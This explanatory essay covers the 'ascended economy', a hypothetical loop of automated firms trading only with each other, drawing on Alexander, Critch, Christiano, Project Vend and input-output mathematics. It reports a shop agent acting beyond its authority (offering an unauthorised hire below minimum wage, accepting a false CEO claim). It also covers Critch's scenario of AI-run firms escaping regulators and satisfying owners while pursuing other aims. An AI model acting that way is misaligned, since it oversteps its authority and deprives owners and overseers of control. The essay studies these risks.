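# The ascended economy: automated firms that trade only with one another

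## The 2016 essay and its two-firm example

An ascended economy is a hypothetical economy in which automated firms own, finance and supply one another, and nothing they make reaches people any longer. Scott Alexander named the idea on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in May 2016. It first came up on 28 May in *Book Review*, a long discussion of *The Age of Em* by the economist Robin Hanson. Many readers questioned the idea, and two days later Alexander answered them in a separate essay, *Ascended Economy?*. He offered no data or formal model, and he warned in the first line that he was speculating. His one very small example, a steel company and a mining-robot company that supply each other forever, is simple enough for a reader to check.

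### From copied workers to no people at all

Hanson's book is about "ems", human minds scanned from living brains and run as software. Employers could copy a good em as often as they liked, so wages would fall to the cost of the computer time, and Hanson thinks the economy might then double every month, or even every day. Ordinary people would be too slow to work in it, but they would live on their investments and become extremely rich. Hanson does not regard this as a bad future, since most ems would be copies of people who like hard work, and they would live in pleasant virtual surroundings.

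Alexander suspected that an economy of ems, or emulated minds, was an early stage of something worse. An employer who can copy a mind can probably also edit it, and in the Slate Star Codex review he described ems who are on permanent simulated stimulants, whose boss controls their sense of reward, and who think only about their task. He saw "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such workers and a world with no people in it. So he imagined a scale that runs from the present, through ems who get time off and then ems who get none, to what he called "Nick Land's Ascended Economy".

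The British philosopher Nick Land has argued for decades that capitalism runs itself and doesn't need human purposes. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that his work had been guided for twenty years by the question of whether capitalism and artificial intelligence are heading for the same end. A year after Alexander's essay, Land (2017) described capital as a positive feedback circuit, in which commerce and industry keep stimulating each other and each round makes the next one larger: "It grows in order to grow. Mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

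In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê suggested a more ordinary version of this to Land, in which competition forces producers to spend most of their profits on better equipment instead of their own enjoyment, so that the equipment becomes the goal. Land agreed with most of it but added that societies have usually been good at containing the process.

Alexander called his essay "inspired by" Land because he was not sure he had understood Land correctly. He thought Land had confused a maximally efficient economy with God, and he called the result a dystopia. His essay also does not rely on a grand historical force. It reaches that outcome through one company and a series of sensible business decisions.

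### The battery company

The company makes batteries for electric cars. Like any firm, it buys materials, labour and equipment and sells what it makes from them. Its profit is the sales money left after paying its costs. Shareholders own the company, and each share carries a claim on the profit and a vote on who runs it.

The batteries go to a carmaker, which builds them into cars. A battery is therefore an intermediate good, which a firm buys to use up in making something else. The final customer is a suburban mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. Economists call her spending consumption because she wants the car for her own use. If the battery company buys a new assembly machine, that spending is investment, since it pays for the means of producing more batteries later.

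At the start, the company is full of people who want things other than profit. The inventor believes technology will improve the human race, and the workers have families to support. The chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement.

In the Slate Star Codex essay, the company then replaces its inventor with a genetic algorithm (a program that generates many designs, keeps the best and varies them again). Robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program for running businesses replaces the chief executive. Alexander observes that each replacement is a good decision if the aim is profit, and the shareholders could approve all of them without any change in what they want for themselves. The only people still involved with the company are those who collect the profit and those who drive the cars.

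Alexander then removes the human owner and the mother with her car. The firm now belongs to a venture capital fund (a pool of money that buys stakes in young companies) controlled by an algorithm, and it makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials. The batteries are still intermediate goods, but the trucks are equipment, so buying them is investment, and nobody at the end of the chain consumes anything. Alexander calls the firm "an appendage of Global Development".

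Finally, Alexander supposes that the same has happened everywhere. Algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies, which make goods for other algorithm-run companies. Such an economy could dig mines, lay railways and build factories for robots, and it would show all the signs of growth that economies do today. Alexander calls it "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless", and compares it to a strategy game in which the player mines resources to build weapons to conquer territory that holds more resources.

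He had told the story slightly differently in a review two days before. There, banks that lend the company money replace the human shareholders, and at the final stage "there are no humans left" because keeping them is inefficient. In the essay, people still exist but have become "irrelevant to most economic activity". This is the more interesting claim, because it means that an economy could stop serving people who are alive and still want to buy things.

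Profit explains why a company would replace its inventor, its workers and its chief executive, but it doesn't explain the later steps nearly as well. A company cannot dismiss its shareholders to save money, because the savings go to them, and it has no reason to turn away car buyers unless the truck makers pay better. Alexander simply asks the reader to imagine that both steps have happened. When a commenter called Jill asked on Slate Star Codex why the rich would ever give up their power and money to machines, he replied that they would let an AI be chief executive but keep the stock themselves, which leaves the battery company with human owners.

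The review does give a reason for each departure. The economy needs people "only as laborers, investors, and consumers", Alexander wrote, and he thought people were already losing all three roles because robots may be more efficient than workers, trading algorithms are pushing out human investors, and most consumers are already companies, governments and other organisations. The claim about consumers is the weakest. A company that buys steel to make something it will sell does not consume the steel in the economist's sense, and there is usually a person further down the line. The hard question is whether there has to be one, and the battery company example can't settle it because Alexander assumes the answer.

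### Steel for robots, robots for steel

The second of the four parts of the Slate Star Codex essay describes two companies. One makes mining robots from steel and sells them "either for money or for steel below a certain price". The other uses mining robots to produce steel, which it sells for money or "for mining-robots below a certain price". According to the essay, the two could settle into trading with each other, with no human customers, and end up "tiling the universe with steel and mining-robots" whether or not anybody else wanted either.

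The condition on price matters because the loop works only if some rate of exchange suits both firms. Alexander gives no figures, but suppose that the robot company will accept ten tonnes of steel or more for a robot, and that the steel company will give up to twelve. At eleven tonnes both accept, and no money needs to change hands. If the robot company held out for thirteen, there would be no deal, and each firm would have to look for a buyer with cash. The two firms must also offer each other better terms than outsiders do, because both will still take money from anyone who has it. They could therefore stop selling to people without any plan to exclude them, just because people offered worse terms.

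The steel company and the robot company form about the smallest possible closed loop, a group of firms that buy all their inputs from one another and sell all their output to one another. The steel is an intermediate good because the robot company uses it up. The robots are equipment, so the steel company is investing when it buys them. The loop has no consumption and no final customer.

The example is also heavily simplified. It treats steel as something that is mined, but miners dig iron ore, which a steelworks turns into steel with a great deal of heat. It leaves out the furnace, fuel, electricity, spare parts and premises the two companies would need. Alexander conceded that the real economy is "a zillion times more complex" and that he was nowhere near knowing whether a whole self-sustaining economy could form such a loop, though he guessed that "you only need one."

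In the next paragraph, Alexander objects to his own argument. Firms first arose to sell things to people, and later firms arose to sell things to those firms, so nobody would ordinarily pay to create a loop that serves no people. A very rich person could finance one, but Alexander can't think why anyone would. He therefore expects a loop to form only by accident.

The essay's example of a real accident is a pair of bidding algorithms that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. The case shows that two programs can become locked together without anyone intending it, but it is rather poor evidence for an economy of automated firms. The algorithms only changed a price. They produced and consumed nothing, and neither supplied the other with anything it needed to keep operating.

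### Companies that nobody can regulate

Alexander quite liked the idea of governments and charities giving every citizen a few shares in the automated economy, and thought this would be a really good outcome for a while. He was more afraid of what the automated firms would do in the meantime than of the loop, and that fear applies even if people own every share.

A company has the simple goal of making money, but the public wants it to do so without poisoning rivers, using slave labour or suing its critics into silence. Governments try to close this gap with rules. Companies look for loopholes or try to capture the regulators, and in Alexander's view they usually succeed. He expected automated firms to be much worse, because they would have only the scruples their programmers gave them, and many might exist as software that spans national borders and pays in cryptocurrency.

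This is why Alexander wrote that an ascended economy "reduces the political problem of regulating corporations to the scientific problem of Friendly AI". Friendly AI was the usual name at the time for the task of building an artificial intelligence whose goals are good for people, and Alexander thought it extremely hard. If Brazil forbids paving over the Amazon, for example, programmers might tell a superintelligent company both to maximise its value and to obey local law. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already doubted that adding prohibitions to a goal could control an AI, and Alexander thought that a clever enough system would always find a loophole. He added that a firm told to maximise shareholder value has not been told to keep its shareholders alive, and might do without them if other automated firms were ready to replace them as investors.

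His concrete example was a smaller one, a ride-hailing program that nobody owns. It would take payment in Bitcoin and use a little of it to reward anyone who lent it computing power. He argued that the police could arrest the programmer but could not destroy the company without arresting every driver and passenger. A commenter called Aaron pointed out that a government could make Apple, Google and Amazon remove the app from their stores. Few people would install it another way, and a ride service with few users is not much use. That objection seems right for ride-hailing, which needs many ordinary customers, but it applies much less to a firm whose only customers are other programs.

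Near the end of the essay, Alexander wrote, "I don't think the future will be like this." He thought it was not weird enough, and he expected a superintelligence to emerge suddenly from some laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. He forecast something like the ascended economy if human-level AI proves hard, no sudden explosion of intelligence comes soon, and growth is fast, as Hanson assumes, but machines do the work that Hanson gives to ems. Even then, he thought it would probably not be so bad for the first couple of years.

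### What the two companies leave open

The example of the steel and robot companies is separate from the forecast, and it raises two questions that do not depend on whether anyone expects it to come true. The first is whether the pair can run at all. The robots must bring in enough steel to build their own replacements, or the loop shrinks to nothing. The second is whether the pair can be profitable. Profit is an odd goal if the only goods on sale are more steel and more robots, and a firm that cannot sell all it makes may stop making it.

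Alexander supposed that humans would always be "the stockholders of last resort", then added in brackets "is this right?". If he was right, some person could end the two firms' arrangement by ordering the robot company to sell for money. If he was wrong, the loop could still fail, because robots wear out, mines run dry, and an outsider may eventually want the steel badly enough to pay more for it or seize it.

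## How people could drop out of firms one role at a time

Profit largely explains why the battery company loses its workers and managers, but it only partly explains the loss of its investors and doesn't seem to explain the loss of its customers. Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex applies the same explanation to every departure: "At each step you can gain efficiency by eliminating humans".

### Workers

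An employer who replaces a worker with software saves the wage. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter for economists, describes other gains. Most people dislike work, so firms spend money supervising them. Designers could in principle build AI agents (programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) without that dislike. A firm can also copy whatever one agent learns to all its other agents, whereas a skilled worker often can't explain what she knows. Economists think the difficulty of coordinating and supervising people is one reason firms stop growing, so Hadfield and Koh think automated firms might become much larger and spread into new industries. Alexander's steel company and robot company might then merge.

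A small trial gives some evidence of what agents can already do. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that the AI company set up with Andon Labs in an office lunchroom in San Francisco and later extended to New York and London. An agent called Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude model, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic's staff. A second agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and a popular stress ball, and many of its products made a decent profit.

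The agents did the work of a purchasing clerk, a salesman and a designer, but people still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Claudius also had to check with a person before it bought anything, because Anthropic had not given it a way to pay. The lunchroom shop provides no evidence about whether machines could do the digging, hauling and repairs that a steel company needs.

### Managers

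A firm that automates its management saves a large salary and can make decisions much faster and at any hour. The system that replaces the manager has to set targets, refuse bad deals, obey the law and identify who is entitled to give it orders. The lunchroom shop tested all of these abilities, some of them unintentionally.

The first version of the shop lost money over time, partly because mischievous employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second version, Anthropic used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5) and better tools, including a stock list that showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. The shop's trade was rather sheltered, though. Anthropic explained that in the first phase Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without Claudius knowing, so the shop bought from one of its organisers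 and sold to the staff of the other.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which give up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money in spite of Cash. Cash also made an arithmetic error in one message, where it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

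Anthropic made a more useful change when it required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic promises.

The agents were worst at telling which requests they should refuse. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such contracts. Claudius offered a colleague $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. It also believed an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive, so the organisers had to retake control.

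Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. A company that wanted a tougher manager could presumably train one. The models date from 2025, and Anthropic had not trained either specifically to run a shop, so the mistakes are a poor guide to what an automated manager could eventually do.

If most firms had automated managers, those managers would spend a lot of their time bargaining with one another. In experiments that Hadfield and Koh cite, Deng and colleagues (2024) found that language models bargain roughly as economic theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that some agents got much better deals than others, which gives every firm a reason to pay for a better agent.

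It has also long been known that a negotiator does better if he is less desperate to agree. A firm can choose how stubborn its software is, and Hadfield and Koh warn that if every firm makes its software stubborn, deals that would benefit both sides could fail. For example, any price from ten to twelve tonnes of steel for a robot suits both the steel company and the robot company. But if the robot company's agent holds out for eleven and a half and the steel company's agent refuses to go above ten and a half, they don't trade at all, and the loop never starts.

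### Investors

An investor chooses what to do with money and also owns the result. Software can take over the choosing, and Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay gave a sensible reason why it might. Hedge fund managers get very rich by keeping part of their clients' money, so a fund without managers would have an advantage even if it picked its investments no better. His example was the DAO, a leaderless fund that allocated its money by members' votes. He imagined combining such a fund with a successful machine investor, so that people would send in money and later get back more of it with no one involved in between.

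Programs already make many investment decisions faster than any person could. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes high-frequency trading, in which simple algorithms buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. Researchers think interactions between such programs explain the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden, severe market collapse. In a model that Hadfield and Koh discuss, trading programs that learned by trial and error all ended up trading cautiously, as if they had agreed to, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

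All of this evidence is about who makes a firm's decisions, not who owns it. Firms run the trading programs, and people own those firms directly or through other companies. The DAO followed the votes of its members. The original instructions to the lunchroom shopkeeper, which Willison reproduced in *Project Vend*, began "You are the owner of a vending machine", but Anthropic could rewrite them at any time, and did. An owner who hands every decision to a machine is still entitled to the profit. Company law determines whether firms could own one another in a circle, with no human owner.

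### Buyers

A firm doesn't pay its customers, so it saves nothing by losing them. People stop being buyers only if others outbid them or they run out of money, and any buyer that replaces them needs both money and a use for the goods.

Alexander's evidence that this has already happened was that "most consumers already aren't individuals". He gave no figure, and the share of buying done by firms depends on what one counts. If a mine sells ore to a steelworks for $100, the steelworks sells steel to a carmaker for $200, and the carmaker sells a car to a family for $300, total sales are $600, and firms buy half of that. If a parts maker instead buys the steel for $200 and sells parts to the carmaker for $250, total sales rise to $850 and the firms' share rises to about 65%, but the family has bought the same car at the same price.

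The share of sales that goes to firms mostly reflects how many firms a product passes through before its final sale. Gross domestic product avoids this repeated counting by including only final goods and services. By that measure, households are the largest buyers in a country like the United States, where consumer spending is roughly two-thirds of the total. Alexander's claim may well be true of all sales added together, but it isn't evidence that people are disappearing as final buyers.

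AI agents have also begun to take part in buying and selling as people's representatives. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two people whose assistants are both trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One assistant gives way in exchange for a payment, which it spends on something its user cares about more. People are still the consumers in this example, although software does their shopping.

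On the sellers' side, Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms have learned in laboratory games to keep prices above the competitive level, and that researchers have found signs of the same behaviour in Germany's petrol market after stations adopted algorithmic pricing in 2017. Such pricing makes people poorer as buyers but doesn't replace them.

A commenter called Graeme wrote on Slate Star Codex that he could imagine "managerbots" and "investorbots", but didn't think anyone could replace the consumer, because there are seven billion of us. He argued that even if AI made nearly everybody obsolete, a few million exceptionally wealthy people who had owned the first systems would remain. This seems right, and it is a strong argument against an economy with no people in it. But it isn't very comforting, because if most people lived on wages and lost them, they could drop out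 as buyers long before the last owner did, leaving an economy that served those few million owners.

### Does every chain of firms end with a person?

A firm can end up in the loop even if it was founded to serve people or to supply firms that do. Alexander's own objection to the loop is that every firm began this way, so any chain of firms, however long, would end in a human want. But how a firm began doesn't determine who buys from it later. A steel company may open to supply a carmaker and then find that a robot company pays better. If it sells the robot company a twentieth of its steel in the first year and all of it thirty years later, it has ended up in a loop without anyone financing one on purpose. This only requires existing firms to change customers, which is much more likely than the runaway book price that Alexander offered as an example.

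Alexander also thought the chain could drift away from what people want without breaking. If a hundred layers of firms stand between a raw-material company and the nearest person, and each is "slightly skew" to what the layer below wants, the hundredth could be far from what people want. His example was a plan to build floating platforms exactly halfway between New York and London. A computer there could profit by learning of differences between the two cities' share prices sooner than a computer in either city, but he wasn't sure which human need that served.

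Small losses at each layer could add up quickly. If each layer loses 1% of the value it could have passed on, about 90% remains after ten layers and about 37% after a hundred. A loss of 0.1% per layer would leave about 90% after a hundred layers, and a loss of 5% would leave less than 1%.

The multiplication assumes that every layer loses the same share and that nobody corrects the error. If each layer were as likely to add 1% as to lose it, and the errors were independent, most of them would cancel and the hundredth layer would typically be within about 10% of the starting value.

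Hadfield and Koh state a similar condition for AI agents that shop on people's behalf. The agents' mistakes leave prices in line with what people want if markets are large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. This condition could easily fail, because the agents might all favour certain marketplaces, or somebody might manipulate them. Layers of firms that ran on the same software would have the same problem. In the lunchroom shop, Anthropic found that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both were the same underlying model.

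The word "skew" suggests a change of direction more than a loss, which makes the problem look worse. If each layer turns one degree from the layer below, always the same way, the hundredth points 100 degrees away from the person at the start. That is more than a right angle, so its work would run slightly against what the person wanted, even though each firm is only one degree away from its own customer.

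Customers do correct errors, though. A carmaker sends back batteries that don't fit and pays less for poor ones, so only errors that the customer can't see or doesn't mind can pile up. Even a chain that delivers 37% of what it could still depends on its final customers. If families stop buying cars, all hundred layers lose that income. The floating platform would also serve a human want, because it would make money for somebody. Drift would make the economy wasteful, but it wouldn't make it independent of people unless some firm in the chain also found customers that didn't depend on people.

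In a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes (2023), which Hadfield and Koh summarise, the machine economy does become independent of people. Machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some are mutants, which multiply faster than one for one, and nobody can reliably tell them from the machines that work properly. Prices then fail to direct machines to useful work. In every stable outcome, the mutants spread, AI producing more AI makes up all economic activity, and human consumption falls to zero.

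This is very close to Alexander's ascended economy, and it arises by accident, as he said it must. But the result depends on people being unable to tell the machines apart. In a real economy, people who saw the shops emptying would have a strong reason to find out which machines were responsible, and they could use laws as well as prices to stop them.

### Open and sealed markets

Tomašev and colleagues have a useful way to describe how far a machine economy has separated from people. They call a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". They distinguish these economies by whether somebody designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how far they and the human economy can affect each other. A completely permeable sandbox economy that nobody designed would be the same in practice as AI agents taking part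 in the existing economy.

They expect something close to this by default, a vast and probably permeable agent economy that arises by accident. They worry mainly that it would be too open, so that a crash among the agents could spread to everyone else, as the flash crash might have done had it been larger. They therefore discuss partly sealing it, for example with a special currency for agents and controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. No single firm or government can decide how open the market is, because that depends on what everybody does.

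Alexander, by contrast, saw the sealed economy as the disaster. Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", meaning useless to people, and Alexander thought the same of his ascended economy. That is a good reason to expect that nobody would deliberately build a sealed economy, but it doesn't rule out an open one closing later, while people still depend on it.

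### Losing trade leverage

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) examine how AI could lead to human extinction. In one scenario, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Later, such companies also move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply raw materials to the others.

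The move into raw materials matters most for a closed loop, because an automated factory that buys ore from a human-run mine still needs people. Critch and Krueger argue that if some combination of the companies could sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans, people would lose their "trade leverage", the influence they have because they sell something the companies need. Most people would then have no power to bargain for humanity's survival.

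They cite Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that machines could come to have this kind of power over people. They think the companies' resource use and waste would by default be dangerous to humans, unless the leading companies coordinated to provide something like social assistance and environmental protection. Because nobody would have decided to create such an economy, no one in particular would be responsible for making it safe.

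Critch and Krueger present this as a possibility, not a forecast, and much depends on whether its conditions hold. They also consider only the influence people have through trade. Someone who has nothing to sell to a company may still own it, and governments can tax it or shut it down. If ownership and government control both fail, trade leverage is the only protection people have left.

### The Production Web

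*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), which credits both Alexander's essay and ARCHES, tells a longer story in which the boards of directors are still in place. Technology companies sell software that helps managers, and the managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and with factories that can build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" can run without outside input. Within a few years the last workers leave with generous retirement packages.

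In this story, people remain customers for a long time and benefit greatly, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. Nobody can therefore show in court that it has harmed consumers. The firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer follow the money. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time it is certain that the companies have the wrong objectives, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

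Critch tells the story several times, changing the order of the roles. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another the banks automate themselves, and countries with looser rules boom until stricter ones give in. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one person wanders off and different people take turns at the front. He argues that who leaves first doesn't matter much if competition keeps pushing every firm the same way.

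Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their users want), replied that the story leaves out the owners. A firm that serves its shareholders would also automate, join the web of trading firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then give the proceeds to its shareholders. He asked how the aim of benefiting shareholders could disappear if all the machines had it, and why an automated chief executive wouldn't tell the board what was going wrong.

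Critch answered that the board would have cancelled those meetings. Regular checks slow a company down, so the directors tell the software to act without them, even though it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes agreement harder. Christiano was not persuaded. He considered it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while moving away from what they want, or takes people's property and doesn't return it when they ask.

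He also thought that looking after people would put an owner at only a tiny competitive disadvantage. He estimated that if most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, the more generous owner's share of wealth falls by only about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. On the simplest assumption, that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case.

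Christiano's side of the argument about owners is more convincing. If a shareholder asks the company for money and it pays, she can spend the money on whatever she likes, so the economy still has a final customer, however rarely the board meets. If the company refuses, its software is disobeying its owner, which would be a serious fault even if the production web didn't exist.

Critch has a good explanation of why such a fault might go unnoticed. Checking takes time, and a board that checks while its rivals don't may lose business to them, so each board has a reason to check less often. If directors can't agree among themselves to slow down, they would need a government to slow everyone down at once. Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, thought a few large states had the power and the motive to do that, especially if honest AI advisers warned their leaders that they would die too. Critch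 was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until it caused human extinction.

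## When two firms can keep each other going

Critch's production web can run without people only if its firms supply one another with everything they use up. For two firms, simple arithmetic is enough to check this. Alexander gave no quantities for his steel company and robot company, and a commenter called Doctor Mist complained on Slate Star Codex, "Numbers, or it didn't happen." Doctor Mist also compared the pair to the people of the Isles of Scilly, who supposedly scraped a living by taking in each other's washing.

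### Twelve tonnes out, eight tonnes in

Suppose a mining robot brings in 12 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and a new robot takes 8 tonnes to build. Mining and building each take one period, which could be a month or a year. Robots that start work at the beginning of a period are scrap by the end, and steel that enters the robot factory at the beginning comes out as robots at the end.

A hundred robots bring in 1,200 tonnes of steel in the first period, and in the second the factory turns that steel into 150 robots. The number of robots grows by half in each round of two periods, so after ten rounds there would be more than 5,700. The loop grows only because each robot brings in 12 tonnes of steel, 4 more than the factory needs to build its replacement.

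Washing leaves no such surplus, because the islanders have no more linen at the end of the week than at the start. Another commenter, Anomaly UK, replied to Doctor Mist that the companies are mining steel, so in principle they can measure their profit in steel. The extra steel comes from ore, which the example treats as free and unlimited.

The price of a robot determines how the two companies share the 4 spare tonnes. The robot company spends 8 tonnes on each robot and the steel company gets 12 tonnes from it, so any price between 8 and 12 tonnes leaves both with more steel than they spent.

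| Price of a robot | Robot company's profit per period | Steel company's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tonnes | 0% | 50% |
| 9 tonnes | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| 9.8 tonnes | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 11 tonnes | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| 12 tonnes | 50% | 0% |

The two profit rates are equal when the price divided by 8 is the same as 12 divided by the price. The price is then the square root of 96, or about 9.8 tonnes.

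At that price the companies can also sell everything they make. Suppose the steel company starts a period with 980 tonnes and the robot company with 100 robots, and they trade all the steel for all the robots. One period later the steel company has 1,200 tonnes and the robot company has about 122.5 robots (the half is a partly built robot), and they can trade everything again at the same price. Both stocks have grown by 22.5%, which equals the profit rate and compounds to 50% over two periods.

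At 11 tonnes per robot, the steel company could buy only 89 of the 100 robots, and the rest would stand idle. At 9 tonnes, it would buy all 100 and have 80 tonnes left over. Two sensible bargaining programs would therefore have a reason to move towards 9.8, although a program that rarely concedes might hold out for more.

A useful check, suggested by a commenter called Leonard, is to treat the pair as a single company, so that the price between them disappears. The combined company turns 100 robots into 150 every round, whatever its two halves charge each other, as long as it uses all the steel.

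### When the loop falls short, and when people take a share

If the ore gets worse and a robot brings in only 7 tonnes, 100 robots yield 700 tonnes, which is enough for 87 new robots at 8 tonnes each. After ten rounds about 26 are left. Better bargaining can't fix this, because the steel company would lose by paying more than 7 tonnes for a robot and the robot company would lose by accepting less than 8.

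An outsider could keep the 100 robots going by supplying the missing 100 tonnes every round. The loop would no longer be closed, and the outsider would have the trade leverage that Critch and Krueger worried about losing, because it could shrink the whole business by withholding its eighth of the steel.

Suppose that each robot brings in 12 tonnes again and people take some of the steel for bridges and saucepans. If they take a tenth, 1,080 of every 1,200 tonnes remain, and the loop grows by 35% a round instead of 50%. If they take a third, 800 tonnes remain and the number of robots stays at 100. If they take half, the number falls to 75. People can therefore take at most a third of the steel without shrinking the loop.

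People might instead want a fixed quantity, such as 400 tonnes a round. A loop with exactly 100 robots can supply that forever. If it starts with 90, it has 85 after one round and 24 after five, when it can no longer deliver the 400 tonnes. If it starts with 110, it has 176 after five rounds and about 677 after ten. People still get their 400 tonnes, but their share of the output has fallen from 30% to 5%. Such an economy would use nearly all its output to expand while giving people everything they asked for, so a low share of output for human use is poor evidence that people have lost anything.

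### The test for many goods

Real firms use many goods, several of which go into making one another, so comparing 12 with 8 is no longer enough. The economist Wassily Leontief measured the flows of goods between industries in the 1940s, and in 1949 the philosopher David Hawkins and the economist Herbert Simon published a test for such systems.

A group of firms can reproduce itself if it can run each firm at some scale such that the group makes at least as much of every good as it uses up. In symbols, let xᵢ be the output of good i, and let aᵢⱼ be the amount of good i that goes into one unit of good j. The reproduction condition is that there are positive outputs for which

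xᵢ ≥ aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ, for every good i.

Hawkins and Simon's test is slightly stricter, because it requires a surplus of every good. Let A be the square table of the numbers aᵢⱼ, and let I be the identity matrix, which has ones down the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The group can make a surplus of every good exactly when all the leading principal minors of I − A are positive. These are the determinants of the top-left blocks of size one, size two, and so on up to the whole table. The determinant of a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc.

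Making a robot takes 8 tonnes of steel, and making a tonne of steel uses up a twelfth of a robot, so the rows of I − A are (1, −8) and (−1/12, 1). The top-left entry is 1 and the determinant is 1 − 8/12, or one third. Both are positive, so the loop passes the test. If a robot yielded only 7 tonnes of steel instead of 12, the determinant would be 1 − 8/7, which is negative, and the loop would fail. At exactly 8 tonnes the determinant would be zero, and the loop could replace what it uses up but would produce no surplus.

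Nikaido (2018), in *Hawkins–Simon Conditions*, lists the underlying system's assumptions. Each industry makes one good with no by-products. Doubling every input doubles the output, so there are no savings from size and no shortages of ore. Each good has one fixed recipe, so a firm can't make a cheaper robot by using less steel. Any of these assumptions could be badly wrong for a particular industry.

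Teaching notes from San José State University call an economy viable if it can meet any final demand, meaning any list of goods that buyers want for their own use, without any industry having to produce a negative amount. An economy is viable when it meets the Hawkins-Simon conditions. So a group of firms that could supply people with a little of everything could also grow while supplying them with nothing, as long as it doesn't need people's labour. Technology alone can't determine which it does.

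### Wear and bad forecasts

The most direct objection to the two-firm loop came from a Slate Star Codex commenter called keranih, who argued that the system "will always wobble out of true eventually". The robots wear out as they mine, the machines wear out as they build robots, and forecasts of ore and output are never quite right.

A commenter called Emile replied, "just replace the robots". The arithmetic supports this. Every robot in the example is scrap after one period, but the 8 tonnes already cover replacing them, and the loop still grows by half each round. Another reply was that the human economy also has to replace its machines, and manages to even though people consume some of what it produces.

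Keranih was right, though, that the machines in the factory wear out too, and the loop shrinks if the wear is more than the surplus can cover. Suppose that robots build the new robots, and that each new one uses up a fifth of an old one as well as 8 tonnes of steel. The lower-right entry of I − A falls from 1 to 0.8, and the determinant is 0.8 − 0.67, which is still positive. A hundred mining robots now lead to 120 after a round instead of 150. But if each new robot uses up two fifths of an old one, the determinant is 0.6 − 0.67, which is negative, and the loop shrinks even though 12 is still more than 8.

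Forecasting errors are harder to deal with. Emile compared the loop to a thermostat, which works well with imperfect parts because it corrects itself, so a company that orders too much one week will order less the next. This works for small errors, but large swings do more damage because a loop that reinvests everything multiplies its good and bad rounds together. If robots bring in 18 tonnes in one round and 6 in the next, the average is still 12, but the loop grows by 69% over two rounds instead of 125%. With 21 tonnes and then 3, the average is the same, but the loop shrinks by about 2% every two rounds.

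A stockpile can solve this problem. If the companies hold back half their steel each round and build robots with the other half, the loop with the largest swings grows by about 25% every two rounds. This means giving up some growth in good times, so a pair of companies that cared only about growing as fast as possible this year would not do it. The stockpile doesn't help if the average yield falls below 8.

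### Why the profit rate equals the growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945, first published in German in 1937) sets out a more general theory. In his model, a process can make several goods at once, and firms can choose between several ways of making the same good. He started from the idea that goods are made "in the first place from each other", and his example of circular production was a good G1 made with the help of G2, and G2 with the help of G1. Steel and robots are likewise each used to make the other.

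His treatment of machines also answers the wear objection more fully. One process uses a new robot and produces both steel and a one-year-old robot, which counts as a separate good with its own price. Another uses the one-year-old robot and produces steel and a two-year-old robot. Robots can therefore last more than one period, and the model accounts for all their wear.

The model assumes constant returns, as Hawkins and Simon's test does, and an unlimited supply of land, ore and anything else that nature provides. Workers, if there are any, receive only the necessities that keep them working, and these count as inputs much as fuel does. The owners consume nothing and reinvest the entire surplus. Von Neumann's proof also required every process to use or make at least a little of every good, a condition that the steel and robot pair meets. The model fits Alexander's ascended economy rather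 well, though it would be an odd description of any human society.

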